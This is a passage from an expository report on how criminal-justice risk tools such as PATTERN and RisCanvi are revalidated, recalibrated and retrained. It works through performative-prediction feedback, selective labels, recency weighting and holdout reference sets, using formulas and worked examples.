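Berk and colleagues recommended regular updates with the most recent data. An agency that says it has updated a tool may have revalidated, recalibrated or refitted it. Take the imaginary tool that still scored three groups at 20%, 40% and 60% after their rearrest rates had halved. To revalidate it, developers compare its scores with recent outcomes. They would find that every score was twice the actual rate, but they would leave the tool unchanged. To recalibrate it, they attach new rates to the old scores, so that a person who used to score 40% now scores 20% and the ranking stays the same. To refit it, they estimate the weights again, which can also change the ranking. Retraining means refitting on newer data. In Chicago, retraining could have updated the weights on risk factors whose link to arrest had changed, while recalibration could have corrected only the average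 overprediction.

### What the law requires

The First Step Act requires the attorney general to review and validate PATTERN, the federal prison tool, every year and publish the result, according to the copy of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Duties of the Attorney General*. The review must compare reoffending rates among prisoners with similar classifications but different demographic backgrounds. The attorney general then makes whatever revisions he or she "determines appropriate", including updates to reduce any unwarranted disparities as far as possible. This requirement does not set a date for refitting the tool on newer cases.

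The reviews of PATTERN have not kept to an annual schedule. The Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists them for January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, so the gaps grew from 11 months to 15 and then 17. As of January 2026, it listed no later review.

A separate duty to report to Congress on the act expired in 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO also found in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that the Bureau of Prisons lacks accurate data on who takes part in its programmes. PATTERN gives credit for some completed programmes, so such errors could affect risk scores and any model developers later fit to them.

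California's SB 36, passed in 2019, requires each pretrial services agency to validate its prediction tool at least once every three years, using its own most recent data (LegiScan, *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered*, 2019). An agency without such data can use data from an agency in a similar part of California. An amended draft on LegiScan shows that legislators first considered requiring validation every six months. The first validation was due by 1 July 2021, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. The council also publishes annual figures on release outcomes and possible bias.

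SB 36 is stricter than practice elsewhere, where Montana and colleagues found gaps of ten years or more between updates. But it requires validation, and an agency could apparently comply even if it found its tool badly calibrated and kept the same formula. An agency that uses another agency's data also doesn't learn how its own use of the tool has changed its records.

### PATTERN's versions

PATTERN has changed several times since the prison system began using it, as the National Institute of Justice describes.

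| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The prison system starts using version 1.2 |
| 2021 | Staff correct errors in the published scoring forms but leave the weights alone |
| December 2021 | Consultants publish version 1.3, with weights fitted to corrected data |
| April 2022 | The attorney general adopts version 1.3 and moves the cut-offs between risk levels for general reoffending |

The first annual review, the Office of Justice Programs' *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, prompted the corrections. The Justice Department put off changing the weights until it had consulted an independent committee and the attorney general had approved a plan. Moving the cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact by changing which scores counted as low risk, but it did not make any prediction more accurate.

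Version 1.3 was a true refit, but it used the same release years as before, so by August 2024 PATTERN had gone through four reviews without anyone retraining it on newer cases. Reconvictions could replace rearrests as the label once a project with the University of California, Berkeley, has collected the data, but the institute could not say when those data would be ready.

All four reviews tested the tool on people who left prison before January 2020, so none could detect feedback. The institute expected the next review, on releases in the year ending September 2020, to be the first to include people staff had scored with PATTERN before release. It also warned that the pandemic and that summer's unrest might have affected the outcomes.

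Refitting the model more often would only partly solve the problem of old data, because each outcome takes three years to observe. The August 2024 review covered people released five to six years earlier. Even a model fitted that month would have had complete data only for people released by about August 2021.

### When retraining settles

If an agency keeps retraining its tool, the model may eventually stop changing. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved conditions under which this happens. They used the term "performative prediction" for the general problem, in which people act on a prediction and their actions change the data for the next model. Their result and most of those that follow are theorems, and none of the papers tested retraining on police or court records.

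Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases that arises while officials use a model with settings *θ*. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that best fit the cases from the previous round:

*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the *θ* that minimises E<sub>*D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub>[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)].

Here *z* is a case and *ℓ* is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction for that case is. Retraining no longer changes the model at a stable point, where the model that best fits the cases is the one officials were already using. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) says that such a model "appears optimal" on the data that result from its use.

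Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities. The first, *ε*, limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. Another, *L*, limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. The last, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how firmly the data pin down the best settings. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, restate the theorem: retraining converges if

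*ε* < *γ*/*L*.

The model's influence on the data must be small enough. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εL*/*γ*. If this ratio is one half, a model that starts 16 units away is at most one unit away after four rounds.

This theorem may not apply when officials use cut-offs, because a tiny change in a score can then produce a large change in what they do. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a cut-off can break the limit *ε* and that few researchers have studied this case.

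In the county that supervises everyone with a score above 30%, for example, the higher-risk half has no stable point. A prediction above 30% leads to supervision and a rearrest rate of 25%, while any other prediction leads to no supervision and a rate of 40%. The group's scores would therefore keep alternating between 25% and 40%, no matter how many times the county retrained.

### A stable score of 80% for a risk of 40%

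Officials who respond gradually to scores are easier to analyse. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. The recorded rate for a group has an underlying part *s*, which does not depend on the tool, and a part that is proportional to the tool's prediction *p*:

recorded rate = *s* + *βp*.

The number *β* measures the tool's influence. It is positive if a high score leads to more recorded rearrests, perhaps because officers watch the person more closely or a curfew costs the person a job. It is negative if a high score leads to help that prevents rearrests. With plenty of data, each new version simply predicts the rate recorded under the previous one, so

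*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *s* + *βp*<sub>*t*</sub>.

If the underlying rate is 40% and the developers trained the first version before any tool was in use, the predictions are as follows.

| Version | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 20% |
| Third | 70% | 30% |
| Fourth | 75% | 25% |
| Stable point | 80% | 26.7% |

The stable point is *s*/(1 − *β*), and each retraining halves the distance to it. With harmful feedback, the tool ends up predicting that 80% of the group will be rearrested, and 80% are. A validation study would find the tool perfectly calibrated, even though only 40% would have been rearrested without it. With helpful feedback, the tool settles on 26.7%. An official who took that as the rearrest risk for people released without help would badly underestimate that risk.

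The size and even the direction of these errors depend on the form of the model. Under simple addition, a prediction of 20% still raises the rate when *β* is positive, and the formula can produce rates above 100%. Hardt also gives a version that adds the two parts on the log-odds scale, which keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. The stable odds in that version are the square of the underlying odds when *β* = 0.5. A group with an underlying rate of 40% has odds of 2 to 3, so its stable odds are 4 to 9, a rate of about 31%. A group at 60% ends at about 69%. The tool therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups, rather than doubling both rates as it does under simple addition. Nobody has measured which form, if either, describes a real court.

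Retraining reduces the influence of a tool's first version. If *β* is 0.5, two tools that start 50 percentage points apart will be about three points apart after four rounds, even if the underlying rate changes. In this model, retraining largely removes the errors of an outdated first version but leaves the tool's own influence in the data.

This result depends on the underlying part. Ensign and colleagues' urn model with equal crime rates and no reports from residents has no such part, because every new record depends on where the forecast sent the officer. Its starting counts therefore kept their influence indefinitely.

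### More accurate and more harmful

A developer who looks for the model with the lowest error after deployment, instead of accepting the stable point, may choose one that causes more rearrests. When *β* = 0.5, the stable prediction of 80% has a mean squared error of 0.16. If the tool instead predicted 100% for everyone in the group, the rearrest rate would rise to 90% and the error would fall to 0.10, because the additional rearrests make the outcome easier to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in situations like this one, and points out that a developer can choose a loss that favours good outcomes over predictable ones.

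In any case, a stable model's error can be far above the lowest achievable error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that this gap can be arbitrarily large, even when the best model is easy to compute. Kabra and Patel traced such a gap to the model's effect on the spread of outcomes. If a prediction moves only the average outcome, the stable model is also the best one. But if a one-unit rise in the prediction adds half a unit to both the average and the standard deviation, the stable model has twice the lowest achievable error. Retraining doesn't correct this because each round takes the spread in the latest data as fixed.

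### Whether the ranking survives

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. With *β* = 0.5, groups with underlying rates of 10% and 40% end with scores of 20% and 80%. The ranking is enough for choosing whom to support, but the scores would mislead a judge deciding on detention.

Even the ranking is reliable only if the tool influences everyone about equally. In Hardt's equations, *β* can vary between people, and each person's stable score is *s*/(1 − *β*), using their own values. Suppose one neighbourhood has an underlying rate of 20% and officers who respond strongly to high scores, with *β* = 0.6. Another has a rate of 30% and officers who ignore the scores, with *β* = 0. Retraining raises the first neighbourhood's score to 50% and leaves the second's at 30%, which reverses their order. Unequal influence is a realistic worry, because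 Virginia's judges varied widely in how much they used the state's sentencing scores.

The underlying part can also be biased. Hardt describes it as a "stable signal" and gives the quality of a video as an example, but the mathematics requires only that it not depend on the model. In arrest records, it includes the effects of every policing habit that does not respond to the scores. If half the people released in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest 80% of reoffenders in one and 40% in the other, the underlying rearrest rates are 40% and 20%. With *β* = 0.5, retraining ends at 80% and 40%. This preserves a ranking produced by police practice, even though people reoffend at the same rate in both neighbourhoods.

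### Regularisation

Developers often add a penalty for large predictions when they fit a model, a technique called regularisation. Its usual purpose is to stop the model from fitting accidents in the training data. Hardt gives it another use, which is to weaken feedback. With a penalty of strength *δ*, the update becomes

*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (*s* + *βp*<sub>*t*</sub>)/(1 + *δ*),

and the stable point becomes *s*/(1 + *δ* − *β*). Retraining now converges whenever the size of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*, so a large enough penalty can tame feedback of any strength.

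With a penalty, the scores are no longer probabilities. If *β* is 2, the predictions would grow without limit if there were no penalty. With a penalty of 4, they settle at 13.3% for the group with an underlying rate of 40%, while the recorded rate is 66.7%. The scores could still rank groups if *β* were the same for all of them, but the 13.3% is not a measure of risk.

If the penalty *δ* equals *β*, the stable point is the underlying rate, *s*. In the example with *β* = 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 keeps the prediction at 40% in every round. The recorded rate would still be 60%, because the tool influences outcomes. In an ordinary validation study, the tool that gives the underlying risk correctly would therefore score worse, and the one that predicts 80% would pass. Laws that require validation do not prevent this, because a standard comparison of scores with outcomes cannot separate a person's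 risk from the tool's effect on it.

A developer has to know *β* to choose that penalty. Hardt shows how to calculate it from three successive versions of the tool. With no penalty, *β* equals the change in the prediction from the second version to the third, divided by the change from the first to the second. For predictions of 40%, 60% and 70%, that is 10/20, or 0.5. The developer can then calculate the underlying rate without withdrawing the tool, as 60% − 0.5 × 40% = 40%.

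The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If the underlying rate fell from 40% to 30% just before the third version, the three predictions would be 40%, 60% and 60%. The developer would conclude that the tool had no influence and that the true risk was 60%, twice its real value. The method works better for a website that can retrain every day than for a court, where years pass between versions. In Chicago, changes between generations were large enough to hide an effect of this size.

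### Small samples and long rounds

These calculations assume enough data to measure each rate exactly. Kabra and Patel studied what happens when every round has the same limited number of cases. They proved that the model then never settles on the stable point, however many rounds there are. For a single rate, the average squared distance from it levels off at

*σ*²/[*N*(1 − *β*²)],

where *N* is the number of cases per round and *σ* is the standard deviation of one outcome. The factor 1 − *β*² appears because a chance error in one version influences the data for the next.

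At a rearrest rate of 80%, *σ* is 0.4. A small county with 100 new cases per round and *β* = 0.5 would keep missing the stable point by about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points if the tool had no influence. With *β* = 0.9, the typical miss would be about 9 points. A state with 10,000 cases per round could ignore the problem at either value, though it might reappear for small groups, such as the 248 Native American women in the latest PATTERN review. (The formula treats *σ* as fixed, so these figures are approximate.)

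Kabra and Patel offer two remedies, which are to collect more cases in each round than in the last, or to add a penalty that keeps each new version close to its predecessor and grows stronger every round. In the simplest case of the penalty, the new version is a weighted average of the old prediction and the new data, and by the tenth round the new data make up only about a tenth of that average. This averages out chance errors but also makes the tool slow to adjust to a real change in crime or policing. The tool still converges to the stable point, which is 80% in the harmful example.

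The number of retraining rounds also matters. If a tool predicts rearrest within three years, the developers must wait at least three years to see a full set of outcomes under each version. The fourth version in the table, which predicts 75%, could not be ready until nine years after the first. By then the law, the police and the mix of defendants would all have changed, so the stable point might keep moving and a court tool might never reach it. Patrol forecasts can change faster. PredPol refitted its model every morning in Los Angeles, though it used a year of crimes and so needed a year to replace its training data completely.

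Long rounds also have the benefit of slowing the growth of harmful feedback. An agency that looked for this feedback after the first or second version would have time to act.

### Retraining only on people who were released

Everything so far assumes that developers see outcomes for all kinds of people, but courts see them only for defendants they release. Valdrighi and colleagues added this gap to the theory. In their set-up, a model scores everyone, officials accept those who score above a cut-off, and only the accepted cases have outcomes in the next round of training. They proved that retraining on accepted cases alone can leave the model's settings arbitrarily far from the stable point, even if predictions have no effect on outcomes.

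The proof uses a simple example that translates easily to bail. Suppose every defendant would come to court if released. Nine in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one setting, *θ*, which runs from zero to some maximum. Raising it increases the predicted chance of appearance for group B and lowers it for group A by the same amount. At zero, the model gives both groups a 50% chance.

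If the model is trained on outcomes for everyone, the best value of *θ* is zero, since any increase would make the prediction worse for the large group. But suppose the first version sets *θ* slightly above zero, and the court releases only people who score at least 50%. It then releases group B and detains group A. All of the released defendants come to court, so retraining raises *θ* to its maximum to fit their outcomes as closely as possible. If the maximum is 5, group B now scores 99.3% and group A scores 0.7%. The court continues to detain group A, so there are never any outcomes that could show its score is wrong.

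A model that could score the two groups separately would not fail in this way. It would have no evidence about group A, so its score for that group would depend on the developers' assumptions. The proof therefore establishes how bad the result can be, but not how bad it usually is.

It also identifies a limit to the more hopeful results. Hardt's result holds when a tool changes how often each kind of person appears in the data, as long as every kind still appears. A rule that detains everyone above a certain score violates that condition.

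Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to set a lowest and highest plausible risk for each person without an outcome, then fit the model to guard against the worst case within that range. The ranges come from similar people who were accepted. Suppose released defendants with five past arrests have a rearrest rate of 40%, and each further arrest can change the risk by at most three percentage points. If all defendants with eight past arrests are in jail, their risk must then be between 31% and 49%. Under certain conditions, a model repeatedly retrained with these ranges stays within a fixed distance of the stable point, although it may never settle.

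They tested the method on simulated loans rather than justice data. The starting population came from credit score data, and each of the 400 rounds had 100,000 applicants. Among methods without access to rejected applicants' outcomes, theirs ended closest to the stable point. Retraining only on accepted applicants did worse, and a method that also reused data from earlier versions was barely better than retraining on accepted applicants alone. A doubly robust estimator, similar to the one Coston and colleagues used for child welfare, became very unstable, perhaps because a strict cut-off leaves it with no comparable cases.

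The weak point is the limit of three percentage points per arrest. The researchers knew the true limit in their simulation, and using a moderately wrong one did little harm. A court would have to estimate the limit, and if it uses a strict cut-off, it cannot learn from released defendants alone how quickly risk changes among the people it always detains. In an additional test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

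## Discarding old data and giving recent data more weight

Berk and colleagues asked how much historical data developers should discard, and whether recent data should count for more. Both questions concern how quickly a case should lose influence as it ages. If *w*(*a*) is the weight of a case that is *a* years old, developers choose the settings *θ* that minimise

Σ *w*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *ℓ*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>; *θ*),

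where *ℓ* is the loss for case *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, as before, and the sum covers all the cases. A training window of *W* years has the weights

*w*(*a*) = 1 if *a* ≤ *W*, and 0 otherwise.

Recency weighting usually takes the form of exponential decay,

*w*(*a*) = 2<sup>−*a*/*h*</sup>,

where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of two years, a case from 2024 counts half as much as one from 2026, and a case from 2020 counts an eighth as much.

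Discarding old data and giving recent data more weight often produce similar results. If cases arrive at a steady rate, halving a case's weight with each year of age produces estimates about as noisy as keeping only the last 2.9 years of data, and the average age of the data is about 1.4 years under both methods. The methods differ after a sudden change, such as a new bail law. One year later, cases from before the law make up 65% of the data in the 2.9-year window, but have 50% of the weight under the halving method. After 2.9 years, the window contains none of these cases, while the halving method still gives them 14% of the weight.

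*Forecasting Crime with Deep Learning* (2018) trains its model on only nine months of records, on the grounds that crime trends shift and old records lose relevance. The model forecasts the next three months, and then the window moves forward by three months. In lending, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) retrains on the previous three years, so the model for 2015 learns from loans issued between 2012 and 2014. Some crime models, including PredPol's formula and the model in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), let the effect of each crime fade but keep a fixed background rate.

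### How much weight new cases deserve

Suppose a county wants to estimate one rearrest rate from *m* old cases and *n* new ones. The true rate has moved by *d* since the old cases, and each outcome has a variance of *v*. If the average of the new cases gets weight *w* and the average of the old cases gets 1 − *w*, the expected squared error is

*w*² × *v*/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × (*v*/*m* + *d*²).

The term *v*/*n* is the chance error in the new average. The old average has a chance error of *v*/*m*, plus an error of *d*² because it is out of date. The total is smallest when

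*w* = (*v*/*m* + *d*²) / (*v*/*n* + *v*/*m* + *d*²).

At a rate near 30%, the variance per case is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With 500 new cases and 10,000 old ones, the best weight on the average of the new cases is about 86% if the true rate has moved by five percentage points, and about 22% if it has moved by one. Counting every case equally would give that average a weight of only 4.8%.

The error added by a poor choice depends on how much the rate has changed. After a five-point change, the best mixture has a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the new cases alone and 4.8 for all cases counted equally, so discarding the old cases adds very little error. After a one-point change, the new cases alone still have a typical error of 2.0 points, compared with 1.0 for the best mixture and 1.1 for all cases counted equally.

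A county that must either keep all the old cases at full weight or drop them should drop them only if the rate has moved by more than

√[*v*(1/*n* + 1/*m*)].

The table applies these formulas to places of different sizes, each with 10,000 old cases.

| New cases | Best weight on new average after a 1-point change | After a 5-point change | Change needed before dropping old cases is better than equal counting |
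|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 55% | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 22% | 86% | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 85% | 99% | 0.6 points |

This is why small jurisdictions are drawn to older data. A county with 100 new cases would be right to keep its old ones even after a four-point change, while a large state should drop them after a one-point change.

The county does not know *d*, however, and small samples make it hard to estimate. The square root above is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages, so a county with 500 new cases will often see a two-point gap even if the rate has not changed, and may see no gap after a real change of two points.

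Models with many features need even more data. Among 500 new defendants, there might be only 25 with five or more past convictions, and a rate estimated for that group would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. One compromise is to recalibrate the old model on the new cases. This takes far less data than refitting the model, but it would not have been enough in the Chicago cohort study.

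### Tests of window length on crime records

Crime maps involve the same trade-off. Mohler (2014) notes in *Marked point process hotspot maps for homicide and gun crime prediction* that maps based on several weeks of data have high variance, especially for rare crimes such as homicide, while maps based on several years of data miss emerging hot spots.

The most detailed comparison is *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically*, in which Camacho Doyle, Gerell and Andershed (2021) used between one and five years of reported crime in Malmö, Sweden, to predict where crime would occur in 2017. They divided the city into 16,737 squares, each 100 metres across, and selected the squares that held about 30% of past crime. One method counted past crimes in each square, and the other used kernel density estimation, the smoothing method from the Baltimore simulations.

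The accuracy index in the table is the share of 2017 crime in the selected squares divided by their share of the city's area, so 50 means crime there was 50 times as dense as the city average. The stability index compares the selected squares' share of crime in 2017 with their share in the earlier data, so 1 means their share did not fall. Both are averages across types of crime.

| Records used | Accuracy, simple count | Accuracy, smoothed map | Stability, simple count | Stability, smoothed map |
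|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 2015–2016 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 2014–2016 | 41.6 | 41.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2013–2016 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 2012–2016 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Using one or two years of data was most accurate, while using three to five years was most stable. A square can enter the top group after one unlucky year and then return to normal, but this happens less often when several years of data are used.

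The accuracy figures probably exaggerate the advantage of a short window. The number of selected squares was not fixed, and a longer history tends to spread the same 30% of crime over more squares. That lowers the index even if more crime in total falls in the selected squares. Comparing equal areas would be more useful to a police force with a fixed number of patrols.

The best window also depended on the offence. Maps of arson, robbery and theft lost their value quickly, while a five-year-old map of assaults was still somewhat useful. Burglary was hard to predict with any window, and the best single year of data for it was 2013, which suggests that chance strongly influenced the results.

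Adepeju and Evans (2017), in *Investigating the impacts of training data set length*, tested much shorter periods in South Chicago, using a model from the same family as PredPol's. They started with 90, 150 or 210 days of records and made 100 daily forecasts of burglary, assault and vehicle theft. More data improved accuracy in over 80% of comparisons, though the gains were mostly small. The training sets also grew by a day after each forecast, so by the last one the shortest covered 189 days and the longest 309. The test therefore provides little evidence about when old data become harmful.

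*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) compared ten forecasting models on three years of serious violent crime in Pittsburgh. A simple 12-month average for each grid square was the most accurate at finding lasting hot spots, ahead of neural networks and a PredPol-style model. The researchers chose the 12-month period by tuning on earlier data. Finding short-lived flare-ups required a neural network, which was trained on a moving two-year window.

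Other results also suggest that the benefit of a longer history levels off. *Dynamics of crime activities in the network of city community areas* predicted the number of crimes in the following month. Its R², the share of variation a model explains, rose from 0.379 with the shortest history to 0.960 with 12 months and peaked at 0.968 with 24. Schnell and McManus (2022), in *The Influence of Temporal Specification on the Identification of Crime Hot Spots*, studied 765,235 incidents in Cincinnati from 1997 to 2016. Most streets that qualified as hot spots did so whatever period the researchers used, and extra years of data did not consistently help identify the lasting ones.

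For maps of reported crime, one or two years of data is a reasonable starting point. But these tests compare forecasts with later police records. If past patrols shaped both the training records and the later ones, a given window of data could score well because it captured where police patrolled.

### Waiting for outcomes

A crime enters the records within days, but a recidivism label takes years because someone released recently may still reoffend before the follow-up period ends. The newest cases, which recency weighting is supposed to favour, therefore lack complete labels.

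Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, dealt with this problem in Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Its label is whether a person returns to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, so people released in 2019 could not be fully labelled until 2024. Staff also apply the complicated legal rules by hand and irregularly, so the tool often lacks up-to-date training data. Singh and Castillo wrote an algorithm to apply the rules and used it to label 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as in the tool's current training data.

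They trained new models on earlier releases and tested them on people released in 2019.

| Years of release | Used for | Cases | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Training | 8,177 | 44% |
| 2015–2018 | Training | 1,958 | 100% |
| 2019 | Testing | 1,881 | 29% |

For 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo included only people already known to have reoffended, because nobody could yet confirm that the others would not reoffend. They also tried two alternatives, leaving those years out and including them probabilistically. Both gave consistently lower accuracy, which is some evidence that partly observed years are worth using. They do not report the figures, so it is unclear how much those years help.

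Because the training data included only reoffenders from 2015 to 2018, about 55% of the training cases had reoffended, nearly twice the rate in 2019. The fitting method gave the two outcomes equal importance, which corrects for their overall shares but not for the lack of non-reoffenders in those earlier years. If some characteristic became more common among prisoners in those years, the model would treat it as a sign of risk.

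This may help explain why the new models raised so many false alarms. A simple points-based model wrongly flagged 26% of non-reoffenders in the training data and 43% in 2019. It still missed far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi, 17% compared with 84%. Singh and Castillo then took 78 similar models and gave each person the lowest score that any of them produced. False alarms fell to 28%, while missed reoffenders rose to 31%. Singh and Castillo attribute this policy's success partly to the missing non-reoffenders.

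Survival analysis is another way to use incomplete cases, by counting each person only for the time observed so far. Suppose that 20% of people in older records reoffended in their first year, and 25% of the rest did so over the next four. The five-year rate was then 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%. If 12% of the newest group reoffend in their first year, the updated estimate is 1 − 0.88 × 0.75, or 34%. The developer doesn't have to wait five years, but must assume that the pattern after the first year has stayed the same.

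A shorter follow-up period also reduces the wait for complete labels. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney that predicts new cases or jail bookings within six months. Of the 150 people it ranked riskiest for the second half of 2017, 104 had a new case or booking in that period. Such a model can have complete labels within a year, but it provides little information about risk over the next five years, which a parole board may need.

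### When the newest data include the tool's influence

The weighting formula assumes that the new data correctly measure the rate the county wants to know. If officials have acted on a tool's scores, giving recent data more weight replaces outdated data with data the tool has influenced. In Ensign and colleagues' urn simulations, the runaway feedback loop occurred even though old records gradually lost influence. In Baltimore, by contrast, the long-memory map changed more slowly than the maps produced by the other methods.

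Suppose a group's rearrest rate without supervision was 35% before the tool was introduced and has since fallen to 30%. Officers now supervise the group because of its scores, so the rate in the new records is 20%. With 10,000 old cases and 500 new ones, the formula for a five-point change gives the new data 86% of the weight. The estimate is then about 22%, eight points below the true risk without supervision, while an estimate from the old data alone would be five points too high.

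The developer would not know that the true change was five points, because the records show a change of 15. If the developer uses 15 for *d*, the formula puts 98% of the weight on the new data. A stronger influence from the tool makes the old records look more outdated, so the formula gives even more weight to the records the tool has affected.

Forecasting crimes whose reports depend less on where officers are can limit this problem, so Fitzpatrick and colleagues forecast murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Patrols can still lower the counts by preventing crime. During the year-long Pittsburgh trial, hot spots had 25% fewer of these crimes when officers patrolled them than comparable hot spots under ordinary policing. If officers had patrolled the same squares all year, the 12-month average for those squares would have been about a quarter lower than without patrols. The trial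 avoided much of this by alternating patrols between the two halves of each police zone every week, so no square received them two weeks in a row.

### Averaging the last two datasets

Older data can make retraining more stable even when the tool influenced them. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied retraining on a combination of past datasets instead of the newest alone. Their condition for convergence uses a ratio like the one in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, though it measures the model's influence on the data differently. The ratio is

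√*ε* × *M*/*γ*,

where *ε* limits the model's influence on the data, *M* is the steepest slope of the loss and *γ* is its minimum curvature. Retraining on the newest dataset converges if the ratio is below 1, and Khorsandi and colleagues prove that it can fail above 1. Averaging the last two datasets raises the limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The higher limit requires the population under any version of the model to remain close to a fixed starting population. They also proved convergence for averages of more datasets, but two gave the best guarantee.

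Hardt's simple model helps explain why averaging works. Suppose high scores lead to such effective help that the recorded rate is 44% minus 1.2 times the prediction. The stable point, where the prediction equals the recorded rate, is 20%.

| Version | Newest dataset only | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 14% | 14% |
| Third | 27.2% | 20.6% |
| Fourth | 11.4% | 23.2% |
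| Fifth | 30.4% | 17.7% |
| Sixth | 7.6% | 19.4% |

With the newest data alone, each version overreacts to the one before, and the swings grow. Averaging a high rate with a low one dampens them. (In this one-number model, averaging helps over a wider range than the general theorem guarantees.)

When the feedback is harmful, the predictions don't swing, so the tool still gets worse with averaging, only more slowly. In the earlier example with *β* = 0.5, averaging gives predictions of 40%, 60%, 65% and 71%, instead of 40%, 60%, 70% and 75%. The predictions still end at 80%, because Khorsandi and colleagues' method has the same stable points as ordinary retraining.

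The researchers also ran simulations with credit data, training models on the last one, two or four datasets, the most recent half, or all of them. They measured how much a model's error changed once applicants had reacted to it. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds. Longer histories helped further, but using all the data was little better than using half. The applicants were simulated and could alter their own data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to courts.

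### Keeping pre-tool data as a reference

Pre-tool data can move the stable point itself if they keep a fixed share of the weight. Let that share be *q*, and suppose the pre-tool rate was *s*<sub>0</sub>. In Hardt's model, retraining then settles at

[*q* × *s*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *s*] / [1 − (1 − *q*)*β*].

The table shows the results when the pre-tool rate was 40% and pre-tool data have either no weight or half the weight.

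| Tool's influence (*β*) | Underlying rate now | Stable prediction, new data only | Stable prediction, half pre-tool data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 46.7% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 26.7% | 32% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 35% |

Old data bring the prediction closer to the underlying rate when the tool has a strong influence, even after that rate has fallen by ten points, but make the prediction worse when the tool has no influence. A developer who doesn't know *β* cannot tell which case applies.

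Ordinary recency weighting gradually removes this benefit. With a half-life of two years and a steady flow of cases, records from before a tool's introduction carry only about 3% of the total weight ten years later. An agency that wants to keep them as an anchor has to set their share separately.

A developer can leave pre-tool cases out of the tool's training data and use them as a benchmark. The developer could fit one model to those cases and another to recent ones, then look for groups whose predicted risk has changed sharply. Data from similar courts that never adopted the tool could help explain the change. If the rearrest rate fell by five percentage points in those courts and by 15 in the county that uses the tool, the tool is a plausible cause of the additional ten-point drop.

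The federal prison system has a large reference set for PATTERN in its records of people released before 2020. The Catalan dataset has no equivalent for RisCanvi because it starts with releases in 2010, a year after the tool came into use, and even its oldest cases may reflect the tool's influence.

Records from before a tool was introduced still reflect the decisions of earlier police and judges, so New York's records from the period of unlawful stops would be a poor reference set for a bail tool. Any reference set also becomes outdated, and an agency cannot collect more pre-tool cases once the tool is in use everywhere.

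Researchers in health care have proposed renewing the reference set by withholding scores from some patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) recommends choosing these patients at random and fitting each new model only to their data. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), these patients would have access to the same treatments as everyone else, but their doctors would not see the scores. Researchers could also compare the two groups to learn whether the scores improve care.

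An agency has to create such a group deliberately. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that it is not enough to use people who received a score but no treatment. In a court, most of those people would have low scores, which is often why officials left them alone. The group must be large enough to train an accurate model, but everyone in it loses whatever benefit the scores provide. By the earlier formula, 500 people would be enough to estimate a single rate near 30% with a standard error of two points, but a model with many features would need far more.

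Withholding a score that reliably improves treatment would be ethically hard to justify. In the Dane County trial, showing judges the scores had little overall effect, so withholding them probably did little harm. Even with a held-out group, however, researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

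## Online learning and collecting missing outcomes

Berk and colleagues left open whether online learning has a role in criminal justice forecasting. In ordinary batch retraining, developers collect cases for months or years and then fit a new version. In online learning, the model changes slightly after each outcome. For a single rearrest rate, the simplest update rule is

*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p*<sub>old</sub> + *η*(*y* − *p*<sub>old</sub>),

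where *p* is the predicted risk, *y* is 1 if police rearrest the latest person and 0 if they do not, and *η* sets the size of the step. With *η* = 0.05, a prediction of 40% rises to 43% after a rearrest and falls to 38% after a case without one. Each update also cuts the weight of every earlier case by 5%, so a case has lost half its weight after about 14 later ones. The rule is therefore a form of recency weighting.

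### Why faster updates are not enough

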